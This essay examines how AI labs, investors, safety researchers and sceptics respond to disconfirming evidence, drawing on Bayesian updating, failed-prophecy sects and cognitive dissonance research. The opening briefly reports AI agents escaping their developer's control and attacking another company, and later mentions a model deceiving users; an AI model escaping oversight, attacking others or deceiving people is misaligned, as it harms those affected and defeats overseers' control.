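# How mission-driven technology communities respond to evidence that contradicts them

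## What disconfirming evidence is and how much it should change a belief

A mission-driven technology community is a group of people who build, fund, study or argue about a technology because they believe it matters for reasons beyond money. Its members have beliefs about how fast the technology will develop and how safe it will be, and events eventually contradict some of those beliefs. Two typical cases in artificial intelligence (AI) occurred in 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to release its Grok 5 model in the first quarter but had still not done so by 7 December, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* ("How strong can Grok 5 really be?"). In July, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue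 AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Someone who keeps a belief despite contrary evidence may be reasoning well, because the evidence is weak, or may be resisting evidence that should change their mind. Outsiders often expect believers to resist, and a famous psychological explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that supposedly comes from holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one. To tell the two cases apart, we first need some idea of how much the evidence should change the belief.

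### Who has something to lose

Four communities matter most in AI. Lab staff build the systems and investors pay for them. The AI safety community is made up of researchers, funders and campaigners trying to prevent the enormous harm they think advanced AI could do. Sceptics doubt that current methods will do what the labs promise, or that these methods are as dangerous as the safety community fears.

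Sceptics are not neutral, because they also have identities to protect. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who is among the most prominent sceptics, mentions that he has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against his forecasts. Having made those offers in public, Marcus has a reason to dislike a year of fast progress.

A mission is a purpose that an organisation gives for its work beyond its own profit. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company added that automated research, done responsibly, would "directly enhance human welfare and advance OpenAI's mission". For an employee who accepts that link, a technical milestone is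 also news about whether their working life is serving a good end, so they have much more at stake in it than a customer does.

Organisational identification is the degree to which a person defines themselves by membership of an organisation or cause. Weisman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Antecedents of Organizational Identification*, reviewed 394 articles on what produces it. Prestige is one source: people identify more strongly with an organisation that they think outsiders admire, although in one study of managers this link weakened after ten years' service. A moral image is another. One study found that employees identified more with a company they saw as socially responsible and good at developing its people and products, and found no significant link with its market and financial performance. (Among chief executives, a different study did find a link with financial performance.)

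If the same holds in AI labs, a safety incident threatens something that ties ordinary staff to the lab more closely than its commercial success does. Applying the review to AI labs is an extrapolation, and a larger one for investors and online followers, because the review covered only members of organisations and excluded customers and other outsiders. Weisman and colleagues also note that a negative incident can lead employees to reassess their identification with the organisation. So attachment may affect how people read the evidence, but it may also weaken in response to it.

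### Three kinds of surprise

Disconfirming evidence is an observation that is less likely if a belief is true than if it is false. It makes the belief less probable but doesn't have to refute it. An unwelcome surprise is not always disconfirming. If a fire at a chip factory delays every lab in the world by six months, a missed release date is about as likely whether research is progressing quickly or slowly, so it should barely change opinions about the pace of research.

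A capability that arrives later than expected counts against a belief in fast progress, which staff and investors at a lab often hold. An early arrival is awkward for sceptics, and for safety researchers who had counted on more years to prepare. Whether an arrival is early depends on what each person expected. OpenAI had set a target of September 2026 for its AI research intern, so by its own account the system came on schedule. Its announcement was strong disconfirming evidence for anyone who had thought such a system was ten years away, provided they accepted OpenAI's description of it.

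A system that turns out less safe than its makers expected is evidence against their beliefs about its controls. These beliefs are separate from beliefs about timing, because a lab can meet every release date with controls that do not work, and a delay is no reason to think a model will be safe. One event can also surprise people in two of these ways at once. Agents that escape their developer's control and attack another company are worse controlled than the developer thought, and perhaps also more capable than a sceptic thought.

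### Bayes' rule and two worked examples

Updating means changing one's confidence in a belief in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives how large the change should be. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which are the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a belief is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does. A ratio above 1 favours the belief, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio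 of exactly 1 gives no reason to change it, however dramatic the evidence is.

Suppose an engineer is 70% confident that progress at her lab is fast. She thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving on time if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The lab misses the milestone. The chance of a miss was 40% under fast progress and 90% under slow progress, so the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44. Multiplying her prior odds of 7 to 3 (2.33) by this ratio gives about 1.04, which lowers her confidence to about 51%. She should be much less confident than before, but she may still think fast progress is slightly more likely than not. A second miss of the same kind, with causes unrelated to the first, would lower her confidence to about 32%.

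An outside observer might think there is a 20% chance that a lab's safety controls are inadequate. He also thinks a serious incident has a 40% chance of happening in a given period if the controls are inadequate and a 5% chance if they are adequate. If an incident happens in that period, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so his prior odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

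The incident changes the observer's belief much more than the missed date changes the engineer's, because the probability of an incident depends more on which hypothesis is true. Good labs miss dates fairly often, while well-controlled systems in this example seldom cause serious incidents. A period without a serious incident is weak evidence of safety, since even badly controlled systems get through most periods without one. It would have lowered the observer's suspicion only from 20% to about 14%.

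In practice people will disagree about the inputs. Suppose a defender of the lab starts from the same 20% but thinks that even adequate controls allow a serious incident 20% of the time, because the technology is new and everyone is still learning. For her the ratio is 2, and the incident raises her estimate only to 33%. She and the observer now differ by a factor of two because they disagree on a factual question, which is how often well-run labs have serious accidents.

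A similar dispute surrounds missed dates. In April 2024, Marcus recalls, Musk guessed that AI smarter than any single human would probably exist around the end of 2025; in August 2026 he forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus reads this as the same forecast with the date quietly moved. The wordings differ, and a defender could say that Musk's dates are always optimistic and nobody should read much into them. That defence is legitimate. If such a forecaster meets his dates only 15% of the time when progress is fast and 10% when it is slow, a miss lowers the engineer's 70% by about one point. But then the date was also almost no evidence when he announced it, and should not have excited anyone.

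Older evidence suggests that predicted dates for AI deserve little weight. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', or either from past predictions that had already failed. Those were mostly guesses about the distant future, though, and a company's release date a few months ahead should be better informed.

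Two people can also use the same likelihood ratio and finish on opposite sides. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) imagines a group of Democrats and Republicans who read a study supporting human-caused climate change and all give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne's confidence that humans are causing climate change rises from 33% to 60%, so she now believes it, while Rita's rises from 1% to 3%, so she still doesn't. Ron and Rose don't change their views because they had already read the study and taken it into account. Polls before and after would show the parties further apart, and a careless researcher would blame bias, though nobody in the group was biased. The same mistake can happen with labs. Engineers who knew in January that a model would not ship by March have nothing left to revise when March ends, and outsiders can easily mistake their calm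 for denial.

### Why one failure need not sink a belief

Every forecast depends on more than one belief. A forecast of a model's release date depends on a belief about the pace of research, but also on assumptions that the data centre will be ready, that the training software will work, and that nobody will decide to hold the model back. These are auxiliary assumptions, which link a belief to a prediction. When the prediction fails, a person can give up one of them instead of the belief.

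The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed experiment shows that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is wrong, but not which one. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations of where an eighth would have to be led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers again proposed a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only with Einstein's general relativity,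 which replaced Newton's theory.

According to *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), Le Verrier died believing in Vulcan, and many astronomers reported seeing it. He had used the same method twice, and he could not have known from the method itself that it would fail the second time.

Gershman, a psychologist, uses probability to work out who should take the blame. Call the central belief h, the auxiliary assumption a and the failed prediction d, and suppose that the failure rules out only the combination of h and a. Then, by a formula he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

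P(h given d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

Suppose another engineer is 90% sure that progress is fast and only 60% sure that the new training software will work, and that with both in place the model would certainly have been on time. When the model is late, the formula lowers her confidence in fast progress from 90% to 78% and, if she had thought the two questions independent, her confidence in the software from 60% to 13%. So she is right to blame the software and go on believing in fast progress. But if she had been 95% sure of the software beforehand, the same delay should have cut her confidence in fast progress to 31%.

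Gershman insists that the stubborn belief in the first result follows from a strong prior and an auxiliary hypothesis that was already in doubt, and is no sign of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants. He claims only that a perfectly rational person could behave like this, and he leaves open whether real people are being rational when they do. Philosophers also disagree about how much the mathematics settles. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the older, standard Bayesian answer to Duhem and Quine begs the question, and offers his own. In practice, an engineer can excuse almost anything if she decides only after the delay that she had been 60% sure of the software, when she had really been 95% sure.

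Musk offered an explanation of this kind in November 2026, when he said that Grok 4.8, a model due before Grok 5, had taken longer partly because xAI had rewritten its software, as EconoTimes reported in *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). 凤凰网 puts the rewrite at roughly six to eight months. A rewrite is a believable reason for a delay, but it can explain Grok 5's missed first quarter only if the work began before that quarter ended. It can explain the earlier slip from a planned launch at the end of 2025, which R&D World reported, only if the work began earlier still.

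### Signs of bias

Public confidence is a poor guide to what people have concluded. An executive raising money has a reason to sound sure whatever he privately thinks, and a group's average belief can rise because doubters left, without anyone changing their mind. Bias is a fault in how a person weighs evidence. Bayes' rule cannot prevent it, because the rule only covers how to update a belief once a person has a likelihood ratio. Kahan explains that a person who sets the ratio by what they already believe is showing confirmation bias, while a person who sets it by what their group would like them to believe is protecting an identity. Both can then do the arithmetic correctly, so their bias shows, if at all, in how they treat different pieces of news.

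The most familiar sign of bias is unequal scrutiny of good and bad news. A lab might accept a record test score the day it comes in but spend months questioning the method of an unfavourable safety evaluation. A sceptic might check every AI success for leaked answers but repeat every report of an AI failure without checking it. Gershman describes an experiment in which Eil and Rao asked people to estimate how they ranked in intelligence and looks, then told them whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen participant. People updated about as much as Bayes' rule requires when the news was good, but discounted it when it was bad.

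Giving bad news less weight than good news can be reasonable, since people should discount feedback in whichever direction they have good reason to think it unreliable. Gershman and his co-workers tested this with a gold-prospecting game. They told some players that a tycoon sometimes added gold to the mine, and others that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks. Players sensibly learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, though overall they still learned more from good news than from bad. Unequal scrutiny therefore points to bias only where the person cannot say why the bad news should be less reliable than the good.

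Explanations that appear only after a prediction fails deserve suspicion because, as the second engineer's case shows, a doubt excuses the failure only if it existed beforehand. Armstrong and Sotala recommend putting AI predictions in a form that can be checked by observation and making their hidden assumptions explicit. Doing this before the predicted date makes it much harder to invent a doubt later. A late explanation can still gain support by predicting something new, as the Neptune hypothesis did. Musk expects future models to benefit from the rewritten software, and on 10 November he guessed that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. If the next models come quickly, his explanation will look considerably more credible than it does now.

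Some beliefs survive because their holders let nothing count against them. A lab's managers might treat a quiet year as proof that the controls work and a detected incident as proof that the monitoring works. A safety campaigner can do the reverse, treating every incident as proof of danger and every quiet year as proof that the systems are hiding it. Probability theory does not allow an outcome and its opposite to both support the same belief. For the first engineer, a milestone met on time would have raised her confidence from 70% to 93%, so a miss had to lower it. Her confidence after each outcome, weighted by the probability she gave that outcome (45% for on time and 55% for a miss), averages to the 70% she started with. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* makes a related point with two cave dwellers and a rock. Grek's theory gives a 95% probability that the rock will fall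 when Thag lets go, and Thag's gives 33%. The rock falls, which favours Grek's theory by about 3 to 1. She could gain that support only by accepting that she would look foolish if the rock flew upwards.

Belief change that depends on who reports the evidence is the hardest sign to interpret. Kahan describes a study in which he and two colleagues showed members of the public the credentials of eminent scientists and asked whether each was an expert on a risk such as global warming or nuclear waste. Half the participants were told that the scientist thought the risk was high, and half that he thought it was low. Although the credentials were the same, people's ratings of his expertise depended heavily on whether he agreed with their own cultural group. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), Kahan calls this sort of design the best test there is of politically motivated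 reasoning. It keeps the evidence fixed, changes only what the evidence means for the group, and checks whether people give it a different weight. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand doubt that such designs isolate the motive, and argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the field's standard designs often undermine causal inference.

The difficulty is worse outside the laboratory, because sources there really do differ in reliability. OpenAI announced its research intern one day after acknowledging another incident of misaligned behaviour. A reader could reasonably have trusted the admission more, since it went against the company's interests while the announcement served them. But a reader who uses that rule has to apply it to everybody. A sceptic who reports that AI has failed again is saying what suits him, so his word should carry extra weight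 when he concedes that a system has done something he thought impossible.

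## What happened to groups whose predictions failed

Researchers who followed groups through failed predictions have generally found little sign that believers then tried harder to convert others. The common view that they do, and that their belief grows stronger, owes much of its fame to *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who had joined a small group near Chicago that was expecting a catastrophic flood. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, later used newly unsealed papers of Festinger's to argue that the book misreports what the group did.

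### The theory and the flying-saucer group

Suppose a man quits his job because he expects the world to end on Tuesday. On Wednesday he knows that he gave up his job for a false prediction, which in Festinger's theory produces cognitive dissonance. He could end the dissonance by admitting his mistake, but that would be very painful, so he looks for an explanation that saves the belief. He then tries to convert other people, because each convert makes the belief seem more likely to be true.

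Festinger and his co-authors did not expect this after every failure. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions that they set:

1. The believers are deeply convinced.
2. They have acted on the belief in important ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
4. Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
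5. The believers have the support of others who share the belief.

The Chicago group seemed to qualify. Its leader, a housewife named Dorothy Martin (the book calls her Marian Keech), believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician, and his wife Lillian. Shortly before the predicted flood, Michigan State University dismissed Charles from its health centre for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

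The three psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. On 20 December they waited for the saucer with the others, who had removed all metal from their clothes and learned a password. It didn't come, and early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood. Members who had been turning most reporters away now contacted the press and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping that the aliens would still come.

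This change in how the group treated the press was the psychologists' main evidence that the failed prediction had increased recruiting. They suggested that the same process might explain why the followers of Jesus spread their faith after his execution. A year later, Festinger published his general theory of cognitive dissonance and used Martin's group as an example.

### What Festinger's papers show

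The argument of *When Prophecy Fails* depends on the group having recruited little before the failure and much more after it. Kelly found that Martin's group had already been recruiting for months. In April 1954, Martin recorded messages that told her to share her teachings and look for followers. In August, Charles Laughead sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that apparently none printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings. The observers' notes also record that Martin resented the local police because she felt they were persecuting her over her work with high-school students.

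Some of Kelly's other examples are weaker. Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December, before the flood date but after the saucers had missed an earlier appointment, so Festinger could have called it a response to failure. Kelly objects that the psychologists drew the line between before and after the failure wherever it suited them. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a visiting salesman of cemetery plots, which the book treats as part of a quiet period. Yet it presents her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on the 18th as energetic recruiting. The material from the spring and summer is enough to undermine the before-and-after comparison wherever the line is drawn.

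The observers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's followers believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had great spiritual importance, and he encouraged this belief. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation as "pretty dense" and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied with a long speech, saying, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the message that cancelled the flood.

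Another observer, Liz Williams, told the group about an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group. They were therefore supplying much of the group's social support, which was one of the five conditions in the theory they were testing.

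The new message soon lost its influence on the group. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In a 1955 magazine article, Martin said she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". The group broke up, and Martin later took the name Sister Thedra and taught new followers for decades, but the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that Kelly examined neither describe nor defend the flood prophecy.

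### How far Kelly's criticism goes

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, reply to this criticism in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that the theory never predicted that failure always strengthens belief, or that the effect lasts for ever. The five conditions show that they are right about the theory. But Festinger and his co-authors also wrote that Martin and the Laugheads kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken and lasting", and the later record does not support that claim.

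The Harmon-Joneses also cite better-controlled evidence, including a 1975 experiment by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson. He gave Christians an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed a stronger belief in Jesus's divinity. This suggests that contradictory evidence can strengthen a belief, but what individuals say after reading an article is weak evidence of how an organisation would behave over several months.

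Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and neglects how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened. All three did continue studying alien messages. Kelly answers that Festinger's group set a narrower test. They counted Christ's failure to return in 1844 as a refutation of the Millerites, the American Christians who had predicted it, but didn't expect the Millerites to abandon Christianity. By the same standard, only continued belief in Martin's own prophecy would count as persistence.

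Kelly is right about what the book had to show, but Gulyas makes a point at least as important. Martin gave up the prediction but kept the belief that had produced it, much as the astronomers puzzled by Uranus had kept Newton's theory. Laughead, in his remark about lifted spirits, was proposing a new meaning for the prophecy, not plainly admitting error.

The break-up is also harder to interpret than Kelly suggests. Festinger and his colleagues blamed outside pressure, which was considerable. Martin's followers had to leave her house on 27 December because they expected the police, and the Laugheads faced a court case over their sanity and the custody of a child. These troubles might have broken up a group that still believed. But a writer in Discover who was unconvinced by the book found little evidence that anyone except Martin kept believing for more than a few days.

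Kelly's evidence establishes that the group in *When Prophecy Fails* recruited before the predicted date, that the observers interfered at the decisive moment, and that nobody has shown a lasting belief in the prophecy. The case can no longer support a general claim that failure makes believers more fervent. But Kelly goes too far when he concludes that every major claim in the book is false, because he accepts that members adopted the new message and publicised it for several days.

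### Later studies of failed predictions

The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden made the first attempt to repeat the book's finding. In 1962 they reported on a Pentecostal group, called the Church of the True Word in the literature, that expected a nuclear attack. According to *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), 103 of the 135 believers who entered fallout shelters stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. Despite this commitment, they did not try to win converts afterwards.

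Balch and colleagues provide the most detailed case. They studied the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a breakaway Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, that probably never had more than 200 members. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. His followers built and stocked shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets on surviving an attack. Balch and two students spent the night of the 29th in the shelters with them. The researchers judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

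Recruiting stopped. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen urged his followers to use the extra time to teach as never before, and he brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Attendance fell sharply, and the sect's branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Even so, nobody in the group under observation defected for six months, and those who then left usually gave a doctrinal dispute or a personal quarrel as the reason. The failed prophecy may have contributed, but none of them emphasised it.

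Jensen and his assistant Neal Chase made nineteen more predictions by 1995. They behaved much as Festinger would have expected, eagerly seeking publicity and issuing press releases after each failure. They variously said that God had granted a reprieve, the date had been a test of faith, they had miscalculated, the prediction had come true spiritually, or another event had fulfilled it. Chase had forecast that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a conventional bomb three months later, he found a biblical verse that allowed an extension of "a season", which he took to mean three months. The leaders also distinguished prophecies, which came from God, from predictions, which were only human research. In October 1994, after many more misses, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record".

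Ordinary members, by contrast, made almost no personal preparations when Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would strike in 1986, and some suggested beforehand that he might be wrong. They went to work the morning after the predicted date. By the 1990s even one of Jensen's firmest supporters was telling prospective members to ignore Chase's dates. A former official said of the members, "I think we're immune to it now." Members put their effort into committees, a choir, a television show and the rules of their new governing council. Balch and colleagues call this change goal displacement, in which an organisation replaces its original aim with ones it can achieve.

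Giving the dates less weight after so many failures was sensible. Continuing to believe in Jensen's mission is harder to defend, because he had written that any religion unable to predict the exact moment of the apocalypse lacked divine guidance. By his own test, the failures should have counted against his religion too.

The Jehovah's Witnesses, a much larger organisation, show a similar pattern. They have predicted the end of the world several times. Kelly cites a 1970 review by Joseph Zygmunt and a 1989 study by Richard Singelenberg of Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy about 1975, both of which found that the failed predictions harmed recruiting. The Witnesses still exist, so an organisation can outlive a failed prediction without any surge of enthusiasm.

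### Do most groups survive?

In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, the religious scholar J. Gordon Melton (1985) rejects Festinger's account of recruiting, but argues that religious groups normally survive failed predictions, which tend to strengthen them. He says outsiders exaggerate the importance of the prediction. For members, it is one part of a larger body of belief, supported by friendships and shared rituals. When it fails, they reaffirm those ties and reinterpret the prediction as an event that happened invisibly.

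One of his examples is Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, at 64, that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. She had a false pregnancy and died. A follower, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when this failed too. Nobody could check his first explanation, but people could check the second claim because he gave a date.

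*The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), a study of ancient and modern believers, explains that this defence is always available because events can refute only a specific expectation, based on one interpretation of a prophecy, and never the prophecy itself. The interpretation is an auxiliary assumption, so believers can give it up and keep the prophecy.

In a 1999 review of the literature, the sociologist Lorne Dawson also doubted the emphasis on recruiting, but he concluded that Festinger and his colleagues were right to expect many groups to survive. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that Melton and Dawson are both wrong and that the most common outcome in the published cases is the end of the group. Kelly says that of Melton's five examples of survival, two disintegrated immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.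 Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source acknowledged that it was defunct, and both men counted Martin's group as a survivor.

Kelly thinks the literature suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose 100 groups make predictions that fail, and 30 of them still exist ten years later. A scholar who starts looking then might have a 90% chance of finding each surviving group, which has an address and publications, but only a 10% chance of finding each group that dissolved. On average, she would find 27 groups that survived and 7 that dissolved, and would conclude that 79% of groups survive when the true figure is 30%. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the groups before the predicted date, as Balch did in Missoula.

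Even without this bias, the studies would not show that failed predictions cause groups to dissolve. Small religious groups often dissolve anyway, and Kelly cites the historian Greg Eghigian's finding that some local flying-saucer groups of the period lasted only a few months. None of these studies compares groups that made a failed prediction with similar groups that didn't, so they can't show what difference the failure made. Kelly therefore makes a stronger case against the claim that groups usually survive a failed prediction than for the claim that the failure destroys them.

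He also finds that groups do better after a failed prediction if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's own revelations. This makes sense because believers can decide they misread the Bible and go back to it, whereas a failed revelation casts doubt on the leader, who was the group's only source.

### The laboratory evidence for cognitive dissonance

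Cognitive dissonance theory has always had evidence beyond the study of Martin's group. Psychologists have run thousands of experiments on it, and many of the most important use a method called induced compliance. Researchers persuade people to write an essay arguing for something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, then measure whether their opinions have changed. According to the theory, people who feel they chose to write the essay should change their opinions more. They can't tell themselves they were forced to write it, so the easiest way to relieve their discomfort is to decide that they partly agree with what they wrote.

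In a well-known version from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper divided 30 students who opposed a campus alcohol ban into three groups of ten. Students who freely chose to argue for the ban changed their attitudes more than students the researchers told to argue for it. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, several times larger than the effects social psychologists normally find. An effect that large in so small a sample is a reason for suspicion.

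Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the design with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They assigned people to write an essay against their own view with a reminder that they were free to refuse, to write the same kind of essay under plain instructions, or to write a neutral essay by choice. The reminder made no significant difference to people's attitudes. But those who had argued against their own view ended up less opposed to the position they had argued for than those who had written the neutral essay.

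This second result fits dissonance theory, but it also fits simpler explanations. A person who spends several minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them persuasive without feeling any discomfort. The choice condition was supposed to distinguish between these explanations, but it failed, so the result doesn't show which is right.

Critics replied that the experiment had not really removed people's sense of choice. Participants in the "low choice" group rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this concern is reasonable, but answer that nine earlier studies, which psychologists had interpreted as support for the theory, reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups.

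Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among people who wrote against their own view, those who felt freer changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. People with strong opinions may feel less free when arguing against them and also be less likely to change their minds. The Harmon-Joneses add that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 paper had produced the attitude change, and ask why anyone would choose to replicate it. That is a fair question, but Vaidis and colleagues chose the experiment because it was typical of the field and better designed than most. If its result is unreliable, confidence in similar studies should fall too.

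The dispute is an example of experts responding to an unwelcome result. Sleegers and colleagues wonder whether anyone would have complained about the length of the essays, or about running the study during the COVID-19 pandemic, if the replication had succeeded. The Harmon-Joneses suggest that researchers who expect to find no effect can bring about that result, perhaps unconsciously. The replicators had reduced this risk by registering their plan in advance and having experts review it. Their sample was also far larger than those in earlier studies, with an average of 1,274 people per condition in the analysis. The largest earlier study they list had 70, and many had about 10.

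Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method and don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance. An essay on tuition fees is also very different from a failed prophecy. But the results make dissonance a poor explanation without further evidence. An observer who says that a company's staff defend a missed deadline "because of cognitive dissonance" has only named their behaviour, unless he can show that discomfort caused it rather than motivated reasoning, financial interest or a good argument.

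### What carries over to technology organisations

Reinterpretation is the pattern most likely to carry over to technology communities. It appears in nearly every case here, including groups that then shrank or dissolved, and it doesn't require religious belief. A company can also say it got the date wrong, or that a different achievement fulfilled the promise, and such explanations are sometimes true. What a group does before the next predicted date may also be revealing. Members of the Missoula sect began to hedge in advance and prepare less, which showed that they had lost confidence in the predictions long before they said so.

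The same sect shows that leaders' statements may not reflect what the rest of an organisation believes. Jensen and Chase were still announcing dates in the 1990s to followers who had stopped listening. Departures can also mislead. People in Missoula left months after the failure and gave other reasons. If staff behave the same way, anyone who counts resignations only in the week after a missed milestone, or relies on the reasons people give, will underestimate the effect of the miss.

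Support from fellow members probably matters, though these studies don't measure it well. We can't tell from Martin's group, because so many of its supportive members were researchers. Closeness did not keep the Missoula group recruiting, but it may help explain why members stayed when the prediction failed and left when they quarrelled. In the same way, someone at an AI lab could stay because of colleagues and friends, even after losing faith in the lab's forecasts.

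The claim that failed predictions normally increase fervour should not be applied to technology communities. The studies of the Pentecostals, the Missoula sect and the Witnesses all count against it, and the case that made it famous is unreliable. Festinger also required a specific prediction and undeniable evidence that it was wrong, conditions that technology companies would often not meet. For example, people still disagree about what would count as "human-level" AI. A lab that promotes itself harder after a setback may simply need customers or investors.

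Technology labs also differ from these sects in that they sell products, and people will pay for a useful product whether or not they believe in the mission. A lab's survival after a missed forecast is therefore much weaker evidence of its members' faith than a sect's survival would be. A lab also makes many predictions at once, about release dates, test scores, costs and safety, and some succeed while others fail. Staff who remain confident after one miss may be giving the successes proper weight or may be counting only the successes, and an outsider can tell which only by looking at the full list of predictions.

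Finally, AI does improve, whereas nothing Jensen predicted was getting any closer. "We got the date wrong" was a bad explanation for his failed predictions, but it is often correct when an AI model is late, and the model arrives a few months afterwards. Someone who treats every revised AI forecast as another failed prophecy will make the opposite mistake to Jensen's followers and be surprised when the technology arrives.

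## How identification with a mission affects a member's judgment

People who identify with a mission tend to scrutinize unwelcome evidence about it more closely than welcome evidence, usually without noticing. The studies of failed prophecies followed the behavior of whole groups, whereas research on motivated reasoning examines how an individual weighs a piece of evidence. Most of that research concerns politics and health, where the bias is real but weaker than commonly believed, and strong evidence still changes people's minds.

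### From attachment to a biased judgment

An engineer might join an AI lab because she believes its work will make AI safe. If an outside evaluator then reports that the lab's newest model deceives its users, she has reasons to hope the report is wrong even before she reads it. If it is right, she may have spent years helping to build something harmful, and saying so could strain her friendships at work.

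The standard account of how such a hope affects a conclusion comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Her paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. The engineer probably has both. Accuracy goals often make people more careful. In experiments that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference, even if they had not yet given their judgment. A lab that wants its staff to read a safety report carefully should therefore tell them before they read it that they will have to defend their verdict.

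According to Kunda, people with directional goals try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The goal affects which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind while they build it. The engineer might remember two mistakes the evaluator made last year and forget the reports that turned out to be right. Everything she remembers is true, so her conclusion feels impartial to her. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers.

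One of Kunda's examples is a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident. A witness says the car was green, and participants also learn how common green cars are. People usually ignore the second fact, but participants used it when researchers asked them to answer as the lawyer for the green-car company. Kunda admits that these participants may have just thought harder, without searching for a convenient rule.

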